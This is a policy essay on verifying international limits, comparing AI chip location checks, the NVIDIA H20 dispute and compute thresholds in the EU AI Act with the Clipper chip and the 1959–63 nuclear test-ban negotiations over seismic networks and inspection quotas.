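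Some of the bill's supporters work on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed it as a response to smuggling, citing an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. It called location verification a proven technology that needs no kill switches (functions for disabling a chip remotely), backdoors or hardware changes. When trade associations asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" first, the group replied that the associations were opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. That is a fair complaint about the demand for global validation, but "proven" is too strong for a method whose public evidence is mainly a rudimentary prototype. A trial in one region would give both sides better evidence.

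As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. In July, Senator Banks's office said that it might be added to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures against Chinese access to chips and chip-making equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Chinese government objected within days (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to all three bills, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of the other two would stop NVIDIA from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Location checks have thus become part of a package openly intended to hold China back.

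NVIDIA has meanwhile moved towards tracking chips on its own initiative. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its tracking software. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date, and that a Georgetown University research centre estimates the software is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or mainland China.

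### What China and NVIDIA objected to

The Chinese regulator's statement of 31 July 2025, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cites the American lawmakers' call for tracking. It says that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technologies for location tracking and "remote shutdown" were "already mature". The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the security risks of the H20 chips sold in China and to submit supporting material. It did not mention verifying AI agreements.

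Supporters of an unready mechanism can therefore cause trouble by exaggerating its readiness. When a lawmaker or researcher says that tracking already works, Congress takes this to mean that it can pass a bill, but a foreign customer may suspect that the chips already contain the tracking function. The worry about shutdown also had some basis in the American debate. Ma and Wu (2025) report in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many ways to install backdoors in chips") that Foster had wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

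An article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times explains why a denial from NVIDIA could not settle the matter. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said outsiders could not quickly check the chip because most of its design was secret and its key software closed. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said some manufacturers had put a small second processor beside the main one to monitor and control it. They described the second processor as a management feature, but Zhou warned that someone could use a flaw or backdoor in it for secret operations. A FlexHEG, the separate monitoring processor that some researchers want for treaty verification, would look much the same to a suspicious customer.

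China also had commercial reasons to discourage the H20. American officials had called the chip outdated and said that selling it would slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had called the chip unsafe and also complained that it was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) found that the authorities were discouraging companies from using it, especially for government work. China might have turned against the chip without any American tracking proposal, but the proposal gave it a good reason to cite in public.

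On the day of the summons, NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and on 5 August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, NVIDIA rejects built-in controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge and consent, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that customers would stop trusting American technology. The company accepts optional software that users control, including software for monitoring performance. It doesn't discuss location checks or treaties. NVIDIA's later tracking requirement doesn't directly contradict the statement, because the tracking uses software, but that software is no longer optional for the affected providers.

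### Whether Chinese experts have refused hardware methods

Before this dispute, some Chinese scientists had endorsed the general idea. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan signed the Venice statement of 2024, which foresaw the eventual use of hardware-enabled mechanisms. Since the summons, Chinese experts do not appear to have said publicly whether they would accept monitors on chips as a way to verify compliance with a treaty.

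The objections from China concern export controls. In *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, Zeng (2025) described the Chip Security Act as turning commercial hardware into a tool for "surveillance and control". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gave a more general reason for doubt at a forum in Hong Kong in November 2025. Sun found it "hard to imagine" China cooperating closely on governance while facing American restrictions on hardware, as quoted on the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm. This objection would apply to any method of verification, including a visit by inspectors.

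There was also a small sign of flexibility in October 2025, three months after the summons, when American and Chinese experts met in Beijing for an unofficial dialogue. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association. Their joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026), suggests that both governments consider "technological tools to trace supply chains" to reduce the costs of regulation. The experts were discussing trade in civilian goods, and tracing supply chains falls well short of accepting a monitor inside a chip. Still, they were willing to discuss tracing when both countries would do it and companies would benefit.

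American critics suspect China's motives too. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarises their view that China will use talks on AI as cover for complaints about export controls. A Chinese proposal for chip monitors might meet the same distrust in Washington.

### The Clipper chip

Both NVIDIA and the Global Times article compared the H20 dispute with the Clipper chip, which the American government announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and listen in. Use of the chip was voluntary.

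The Clipper chip was unpopular before anyone found a serious flaw in it. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so most outside experts couldn't examine it, and privacy groups objected to the government holding the keys. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip when told what it did. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, so the people police most wanted to monitor could avoid it. NVIDIA's statement mentions only a different problem, that flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software.

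Few people outside the government bought telephones with the chip. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone that American agencies could tap, and anyone could get encryption software that gave the government no access. By 1996, the government had effectively abandoned the chip. The flaw had weakened the case for the chip and could perhaps have been fixed, but the government could not have answered the objection to its holding the keys without giving up the chip's purpose.

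Officials raised the idea again after this failure. Later in the 1990s, the Clinton administration offered software companies easier export rules if they arranged for the authorities to recover keys, then relaxed the rules in 2000 without that condition. In 2014, the director of the FBI again asked for access to encrypted devices. The following year, Blaze and other specialists recalled the Clipper chip in *Keys Under Doormats*, a report opposing such access. None of these attempts led to a general legal requirement. The idea was still easy to propose, but opponents could now cite the Clipper chip as an example of failure, and people were still citing it in 2025.

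Protective hardware in general did not get the same bad reputation. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* gives the example of the Secure Enclave, a protected subsystem that Apple puts in every iPhone. It guards secrets for the phone's owner, whereas the Clipper chip held a key for someone else.

### Whether researchers should wait

These cases suggest an argument for researchers to keep quiet about hardware mechanisms until both sides are ready to design a monitor together. Governments and customers judge a monitor by whom it serves. If researchers publicise the idea early, one government may adopt it for its own purposes, and its rivals may then refuse even a cooperative version. The Clipper chip suggests that a reputation for serving one government can last for decades.

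Researchers probably could not have prevented chip monitoring from being associated with export controls by keeping quiet about it. Smuggling gave Congress its own reason to want location checks, and timing a signal is an old technique that lawmakers could have heard about from any network engineer. Many of the researchers who developed the idea were also working on export controls and had no reason to wait for a treaty. If the researchers interested in treaties had been the only ones to keep quiet, the public would have heard about chip monitoring only as a way to restrict China. The regulator's reference to American experts shows that public claims can add to suspicion, but it quoted the claim that the technology was mature, which researchers can avoid making without hiding their work.

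The Clipper chip is also weak evidence against early research, because the NSA designed it in secret and the government presented it as a finished product that outsiders had little chance to change. Earlier publication might have revealed both the flaw and the opposition before the government committed itself.

Early work by both countries helped put the "black box" seismic stations on the agenda in 1962, and it should help here too, though how much is uncertain. A monitor designed by both sides would be harder to dismiss as an American device. But Liu's objection would remain unless Chinese specialists could inspect the actual chip and its software, and American specialists would want the same access to Chinese chips. Companies would resist opening their designs, and export controls would limit what Americans could share. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the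 American government could instead give NVIDIA a defence contract to develop verification hardware. This might produce a good device sooner, but Beijing would probably be especially suspicious of hardware developed under an American defence contract.

Those who still favour hardware research reply that a visit to a data centre can't show inspectors what the chips compute. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* makes the same point. CNAS (2024) argues that chip mechanisms could balance security, competitiveness and democratic values better than alternatives such as export controls and intrusive surveillance. These arguments don't remove the suspicion, but they are reasons to continue the research despite it. The case for putting monitors on the chips themselves is weaker if power probes and network taps turn out to be good enough.

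The Center for AI Safety Action Fund correctly replied that location checks need no kill switch, but this doesn't cover versions of the FlexHEG that would block forbidden computations. To the owner, a chip that stops working under someone else's rules is close to one with a kill switch, even if both governments wrote those rules. Researchers could reduce this worry by starting with monitors that can only report.

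Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as an opportunity to test mechanisms that could later support an international agreement. Such tests would provide data on false alarms, costs and evasion that laboratory experiments can't. They would also strengthen the impression that the mechanism is an American tool, especially if NVIDIA's software and American auditors run it. Under a treaty, each government could use the same timing method but operate its own servers and time the replies itself, though it would still have to trust the secret key inside the other side's chips.

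## How a provisional design or number becomes fixed

Governments can also accept a mechanism or a number too readily and then find it hard to change. During the test-ban talks, they did this with a network that nobody had built, and they could easily have done it with a limit on underground tests that would have restricted one side about four times as much as the other. Lawmakers have since written numerical limits on AI training into law, so there is now some evidence on whether officials revise such numbers when the technology changes.

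### Why early choices are hard to undo

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this and advised decision-makers to prefer correctable choices, where mistakes show up quickly and are inexpensive to fix.

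In a 1989 model, the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a choice can become permanent even if it began as an accident. Two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose some buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, other buyers have the opposite tastes, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once B is more than 20 adopters ahead, even the buyers who prefer A choose B, and nobody chooses A again. Arthur called this lock-in. B may have won only because its supporters happened to arrive first. Economists disagree about how often the worse technology wins. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that even the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, was not clearly inferior to its rivals.

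Arthur's account fits monitors built into AI chips quite well. Once factories have produced millions of chips with one kind of monitor, and inspectors have trained on it and written software for it, a better monitor has to compete with that investment. It would also reach data centres only as fast as their owners bought new chips.

The account fits treaties less well, because a treaty has a few parties who decide together. Bargaining made the Geneva network hard to change even before anyone had spent money on a single post. Every government that can block a change has to accept it. If each has an independent 80% chance of accepting, two will both accept 64% of the time, and eight will all accept 17% of the time. Governments also trade concessions, so one that gave something up to get a clause will want that concession back if the clause changes. And a government that asks for a change may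 seem to be looking for a way out of the treaty.

Collingridge's dilemma applies to treaties, but the timing can be very different. Important new data about the Geneva network arrived within five months, when there was no industry to resist changes but there was already an agreed text.

### The seismograph dispute of 1959

The two governments had disagreed from the start about how provisional the experts' work was. According to Richards and Zavales, when Eisenhower said technical studies were preliminary to political decisions, the Soviet side took him to mean that the studies were a formality on the way to a treaty. The Americans thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible.

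The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers to the 1958 conference, and the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told reporters he saw no need to give the scientists political guidance. The Soviet delegation, by contrast, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who went on to represent the Soviet Union in the treaty talks. Several weeks into those talks, the Soviet side presented a draft treaty of five short articles that relied on the experts' network to check compliance. When the Americans produced new data in January 1959, they were therefore questioning the basis of the Soviet draft as well as a scientific report.

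According to Barth, this affected the technical meeting at the end of the year. The American scientists had instructions to update the estimates of what the network could detect, but the Soviet agenda ruled out renegotiating them. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding legal document, its conclusions as facts, and the new American findings as mere "views".

The Soviet scientists used the report's specification for seismographs as a reason to exclude the new data. The Americans had recorded their explosions with the Benioff, a standard seismograph. Ivan Pasechnik, the Soviet instrument expert, argued that it distorted signals and differed from the instrument both sides had agreed on. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph, Soviet or otherwise, met the specification. Other Americans tried to show that the Benioff did meet it, which is hard to reconcile with Fisk's answer. Fedorov said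 that the Bible "was subject to many interpretations" but that their joint report was perfectly clear.

If Fisk was right, nobody could have challenged the report with any instrument that existed then. A common specification made sense for the future network, because it would have made records from different posts comparable, but it was a poor test of whether to admit evidence. The scientists needed to know whether the specified instrument would have given a different result, and by how much. The Americans' side-by-side trial in Oklahoma and an earlier study of small chemical explosions both addressed that question. In both, the American instruments did better than the kind the Soviet side wanted.

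Fedorov still had reasons to resist reopening the report. The new data came from very few explosions, and the diplomats would never have a stable basis for a treaty if each new set of measurements reopened it. He also suspected that some Americans wanted the talks to fail. He asked Fisk whether Albert Latter, who had published a book with Teller opposing a test ban, had come "to help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that".

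The Soviet refusal delayed a joint technical discussion by almost eleven months, from 5 January to 25 November 1959. The negotiators then became more flexible, and by May 1960 they were discussing building the network in phases. For the first phase, the Americans proposed 47 posts, 21 of them in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets proposed 68, with 15 there. By the end of 1962 the two governments were instead considering a few sealed automatic stations. The original network was fairly easy to drop because nobody had built it.

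### The magnitude limit of 1960

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and under water, but would ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. Joint research would then allow the parties to lower the limit. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the number, though it also wanted a moratorium on smaller underground tests.

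A limit in units of magnitude has an obvious attraction, because seismologists can calculate magnitude directly from their records. To get the yield, they need a formula that depends on the rock. The Americans apparently used this one, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ *Y*

Setting *m* to 4.75 gives log₁₀ *Y* = 1.5 × (4.75 − 3.9) = 1.275, so *Y* is about 19 kilotons. Other formulas give very different answers.

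| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American, behind the 1960 proposal: 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ *Y* | 18.8 kilotons |
| American, presented in Geneva in 1959: 3.65 + log₁₀ *Y* | 12.6 kilotons |
| Soviet, presented in Geneva in 1959: 4.2 + (2/3) log₁₀ *Y* | 6.7 kilotons |
| Nevada, wet volcanic rock (1981): 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y* | 10.6 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site (1992): 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* | 2.5 kilotons |

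By the later formulas, the United States could have tested bombs of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but the Soviet Union only 2.5 kilotons at the site it went on to use, a difference neither side intended.

The limit would also have allowed larger explosions in rock that weakened the seismic signal. In loose sediment, signals are about one-seventh as strong, which lowers the magnitude by 0.85. By the Nevada formula, the Americans could then have tested almost 120 kilotons without exceeding 4.75, if the formula holds at that size and they could find a deep enough layer of sediment.

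An early hint of the problem came on 3 March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in what is now Kyrgyzstan. The Soviet side reported that the waves were as strong as those from an explosion with more than seven times the energy, 5 kilotons, under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter didn't accept the claim because it came without "confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales consider it plausible, and would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5. The Soviet government accepted the 4.75 limit only 16 days after the explosion, so it may not have seen what the result implied for its own tests. It may also not have cared much, since it wanted to stop the smaller tests too.

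A limit written in kilotons would have been nominally equal for both sides but would have led to false accusations. A 10-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site has a magnitude of about 5.2, which the 1960 formula converts to 89 kilotons. A similar problem arose after the two governments agreed in a 1974 treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and many seismologists replied that the officials were overestimating Soviet yields because they relied too heavily on experience from Nevada.

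The 4.75 limit never took effect. It was still part of the American position in March 1961, under President Kennedy. That August the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, offered to give it up in return for more control posts or inspections, and in 1962 the United States dropped it because magnitudes were too hard to determine. The problem was serious even within Nevada. Seismologists had given Rainier's magnitude a margin of error of 0.4, and by the later Nevada formula a difference that large means a threefold difference in yield.

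If the limit had gone into a treaty in 1960, the Gnome explosion in December 1961 would have been the first clear sign of trouble. The two later formulas in the table date from 1981 and 1992. By then American weapons designers might have relied on the more generous limit for decades, and the United States would have had little reason to agree to a correction.

A Soviet proposal from February 1960 dealt with this danger better. Its criteria for deciding which events inspectors could visit would apply for only two or three years. One criterion was that stations had to locate the event within 200 square kilometres, or a circle with a radius of about 8 km. This number was also wrong, because seismologists' estimate of Gnome's position was so far off that the real site would have fallen outside the area open to inspection. But the criteria would have expired by early 1963, and both sides would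 have had to reconsider them with the Gnome results available. The drawback of an expiry date is that either government can use it to abandon the arrangement.

### Compute thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in SB 53, a law it passed later that year.

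These rules are domestic and govern developers rather than rival states. But an international limit on training would probably use the same unit, and governments have adopted the numbers before anyone has a reliable way to check them. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, none of these regimes had an independent technical way to confirm how much computation a developer had used.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives figures for four well-known models. Those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates.

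| Model | Operations used in training | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

Neither threshold picks out the leading models well. The European one includes GPT-4, which was the leading model in 2023 but is now long out of date. The Californian one leaves out GPT-5, which was OpenAI's best model when the law passed. DeepSeek-V3 is below both thresholds, but it matched or beat GPT-4 on most standard tests with less than a sixth of the training computation.

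The European Commission asked outside experts to study the question. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the threshold needs to move in different directions depending on its purpose. To catch every model above a certain level of ability, regulators have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. To catch only the most advanced models, they have to raise it as training runs grow, and those runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

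Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, as in the earlier example, while the largest runs grow fourfold each year. After three years, a threshold that tracks ability would need to fall from 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁴, while one that tracks the largest runs would need to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶, more than 500 times as high. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold. But the Act also lists better algorithms as one reason to change the threshold, which could justify lowering it.

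Erben and colleagues favour tracking the 10 to 20 most advanced models, mainly because regulators can examine only a limited number. The number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

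### Computation after training

Both thresholds are based on the assumption that training computation largely determines what a model can do. This was a better approximation in 2023 than it is now. If OpenAI had quadrupled its training computation every year after GPT-4, GPT-5 would have used about 28 times as much as GPT-4. The estimate in the table is only about three times as much. Some other 2025 models used more computation, so the trend may have continued, but OpenAI evidently found other ways to improve its main product.

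Developers can make a model more capable without further training by letting it do more computation when it answers a question, for example by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. They can also connect it to tools and memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the first method with an ability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that does much more computation per answer. Ansari found that the European and American thresholds and a similar British code all ignored computation after training.

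*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and running computation. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the computation would score the same if it used a hundred times as much to run. This sum would describe ability better but be harder to use in law. Regulators like training computation partly because the developer can calculate it before releasing the model, whereas running computation depends on what customers do afterwards.

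Even training computation can only be estimated approximately. Erben and colleagues report that the two usual estimates, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's size and data, can differ by up to a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. They still regard training computation as the best indicator available before a model's release, and Ansari considers it useful for a first screening. This supports changing the numbers more than abandoning them.

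### Whether officials have used the power to revise

The European threshold should be much easier to change than a number in a treaty. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to update it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, which doesn't reopen the rest of the law, although Parliament and the member states can object.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. By the estimate above, that threshold would have excluded GPT-5, which shows how quickly a revised number can become outdated. They admitted that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

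In July 2025, the Commission was preparing to brief member states on updating the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Venice statement the year before, also supported a revision. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, even though tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months.

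Parliament and the member states then amended the Act itself in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary last updated in October 2026, they wanted to address practical problems such as missing technical standards, and they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They did not change the threshold. It is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026.

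The number began to have real consequences a few days later, on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November, a panel of independent scientists met to plan its work on enforcing the rules. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists subjects such as evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but does not mention the threshold.

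The Commission has therefore been able to revise the number for more than two years, and has had expert advice to do so, but there is no public sign that it has done so. No rival government could veto the change, so the bargaining problems of 1959 don't explain the delay. Disagreement about whether to raise or lower the number probably contributed. Raising it could look like a favour to French and German companies, and lowering it would bring in many more models than regulators could examine. An outdated threshold is also easy to tolerate, because one that is too low only adds models to a list. Late standards, by contrast, keep companies from complying on time, so lawmakers have to act.

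The Act can limit the damage because its threshold is a default that officials can override in individual cases. Developers above the threshold may argue that their model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is powerful enough. An AI treaty could include similar exceptions, but the parties would need to agree on who decides when they apply.

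Thresholds may also influence the technology they regulate. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that rules based on training computation could lock in particular technologies and business models. For example, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to spend more on running its model and less on training the next one. The longer a threshold stays in place, the more companies are likely to plan around it and object when officials try to change it.

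### How the unbuilt network would have performed

A fixed design can also be better than its critics believe. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network of about 170 posts would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, a tenfold improvement on the magnitude 4 that the United States wanted in 1963.

This is an estimate because nobody tested the network, but the comparison behind it is reasonable. In 1994, seismologists designed a global system with about 20 arrays (groups of instruments working together) and 30 single stations. They expected it to detect and locate events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America. The Geneva network would have had more than three times as many sites, each with an array of about ten seismometers.

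The difference would have affected how easily a country could cheat. A 10-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site has a magnitude of about 5.2. To hide it from a network that works down to magnitude 4, a cavity would have to weaken the signal about 16-fold (10¹·²), compared with about 160-fold (10²·²) for a network that works down to magnitude 3. Latter's theory allowed for a factor of 300, so the Geneva network would have made decoupling much harder but would not have ruled it out.

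If governments had built the network as designed in 1960, it would have worked better than they expected when they rejected it. Nobody could have known this at the time. The experts' estimate for first motion was wrong, and the network would have done well largely because seismologists later found better ways to use the records. Stations record many kinds of waves, so analysts could have switched from first motion to surface waves without moving the stations, though they might have needed to add some instruments.

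A treaty that fixed the method of analysis would have been harder to improve. In August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a draft that let inspectors visit the site of any seismic event that seismologists had not identified as an earthquake by its depth or first motion. Less than a year later, Brune and colleagues published their comparison of surface waves. Under the draft, an earthquake clearly identified by its surface waves could still have been open to inspection, and the two governments could have argued about it.

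The negotiators would therefore have done better to fix the posts and leave the analysis open to revision. An AI agreement could settle where inspectors may connect their equipment and let a technical body update the classifiers and thresholds. Even the equipment would need replacing more often than a seismic station, because a network tap built for today's data centres may be too slow for the next generation, whereas the posts would have received the same waves in 1990 as in 1960.

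## How much certainty is enough, and what waiting costs

Calling a mechanism premature assumes that someone knows how well it has to work. Suppose a monitoring system has a 30% chance of catching each hidden nuclear test, independently of the others. A government that wants a 95% chance of catching each test would consider the system far from ready. A government that fears only a series of ten tests could sign a test ban now, because the chance of catching at least one of them is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

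These governments have different adequacy standards, meaning the level of detection each requires before signing an agreement. A complete standard specifies how large a violation matters, how likely inspectors must be to catch it, and how soon. Scientists can estimate whether a mechanism meets a standard, but choosing the standard is a political judgement, because it means weighing the danger of undetected cheating against the danger of having no agreement. Richards and Zavales make this point about Bethe's 1958 panel, whose members were technical experts but also concluded that a test ban would carry small risks and large political advantages for the United States.

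### Seven inspections and three

The clearest example is the yearly quota of on-site inspections each side could make. In 1959 the Soviet side said political considerations should decide the number. In an Eisenhower-era paper posted online by the human-rights group ICAAD, American officials insisted instead that any quota "must be based on scientific facts and detection capabilities".

| Inspections a year in the Soviet Union | American figure | Soviet figure |
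|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Early 1962 | 12–20 | 0 |
| November 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

Later accounts differ on what the last two numbers, seven and three, refer to. Richards and Zavales describe them as numbers of automatic seismic stations, while Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats them as numbers of inspections. Both are right, because the numbers applied to both stations and inspections. On 16 January 1963 the Soviet negotiators offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic stations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The American figures were still higher at that time. A month later, the State Department instructed the U.S. delegation in Geneva to propose seven of each, in *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*.

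A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. In December 1962 Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had offered to accept two to four inspections. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), Dean also denied ever offering three. So Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, while Kennedy was waiting for him to match an American concession. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Conversation*, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later recalled that neither side could understand why the other would not move.

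### Where the numbers came from

The American figures had some scientific basis. Dean explained that the United States had wanted one inspection for every five events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had said there were at most 60 such events a year in their country, while the American estimate was up to 100. At that ratio, the quota would be 12 inspections by the Soviet estimate and 20 by the American one. Project Vela's results then allowed a lower quota.

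But officials in Washington did not agree on the number of events. In early February, William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected 40 or 50 a year, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, used a figure of about 60, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) cited an Air Force estimate of 150. Under the one-in-five rule, these estimates give 8 to 30 inspections. Seven inspections would correspond to 35 events. The rule had also changed. In 1960 the Americans had wanted to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, and nothing in seismology required either fraction.

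Nikolai Fedorenko, one of the Soviet negotiators, told Foster that the Americans had halved their earlier inspection quota, which showed that it had no foundation. This criticism was unfair, because the Americans had new data. But when Fedorenko asked how the number of stations would affect the number of inspections, Foster doubted that an exact relationship existed and added that "political judgments of course came into play". The Soviet figure had even less scientific basis. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three inspections only to reach an agreement.

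On 18 February, the day Washington settled on a quota of seven inspections, the American officer Col. Smith estimated the chance that such a quota would expose a hidden test. His *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* multiplied the probabilities of four things that all had to happen: the stations detected the test, the United States chose that event to inspect, the search area included the site, and the inspectors found evidence there. For events chosen at random, the chance of discovering a violation was 1 in 100 with five inspections and fairly conservative assumptions, and 3 in 100 with six inspections and fairly liberal ones.

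An invented example shows how little the inspection quota affected the chance of exposing a test. Suppose there are 60 suspicious events a year, and the other three probabilities are 90%, 67% and 50%, which multiply to about 30%. Seven random inspections would then have a 3.5% chance of exposing a particular test (7/60 × 0.3), and three would have a 1.5% chance, so by this calculation the governments failed to agree over a difference of two percentage points. Even 20 inspections would have only a 10% chance.

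Actual inspections would probably have done better, because the Americans would not have chosen events at random. Foster thought intelligence could rule out perhaps half of the suspicious events, which would double the odds. The Soviet Union also had to consider the embarrassment of being caught even once. Foster believed it could hide one test or a few, but not a series large enough to be useful. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records that at a meeting with Kennedy on 18 February, McNamara considered six inspections, or eight to ten, enough to prevent a significant test. The Joint Chiefs had never approved fewer than 12 to 20, and thought the inspectors would probably miss every test in a series.

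Smith wrote that the main American aim was to establish the "principle of inspection", and that a poor system would set a poor precedent. He preferred an unpoliced moratorium, with the United States ready to resume testing, to a badly inspected treaty. So on the day the government approved a quota, its officials disagreed about whether it was meant to catch violations, deter them or set a precedent, and a quota that is adequate for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

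### Raising the standard to block agreement

The standard is a political choice, so someone who opposes an agreement can keep raising it. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that two American administrations did this in the 1980s.

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Any explosion near that size was easy to detect and identify, so the only question was how accurately seismologists could measure its yield. In the 1970s they claimed accuracy within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Presidents Nixon and Ford considered this adequate. They reasoned that the United States would notice sustained testing above the limit, and that an occasional large test would give the Soviet Union little military advantage.

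President Reagan considered the same accuracy inadequate. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less. By the same distribution, even a 200-kiloton test had about an 80% chance of measuring above the 150-kiloton limit, so a cheater could not count on a low reading. A single reading above the limit would not prove a violation, because an honest test of exactly 150 kilotons would also measure too high half the time, but a run of high readings would be hard to explain.

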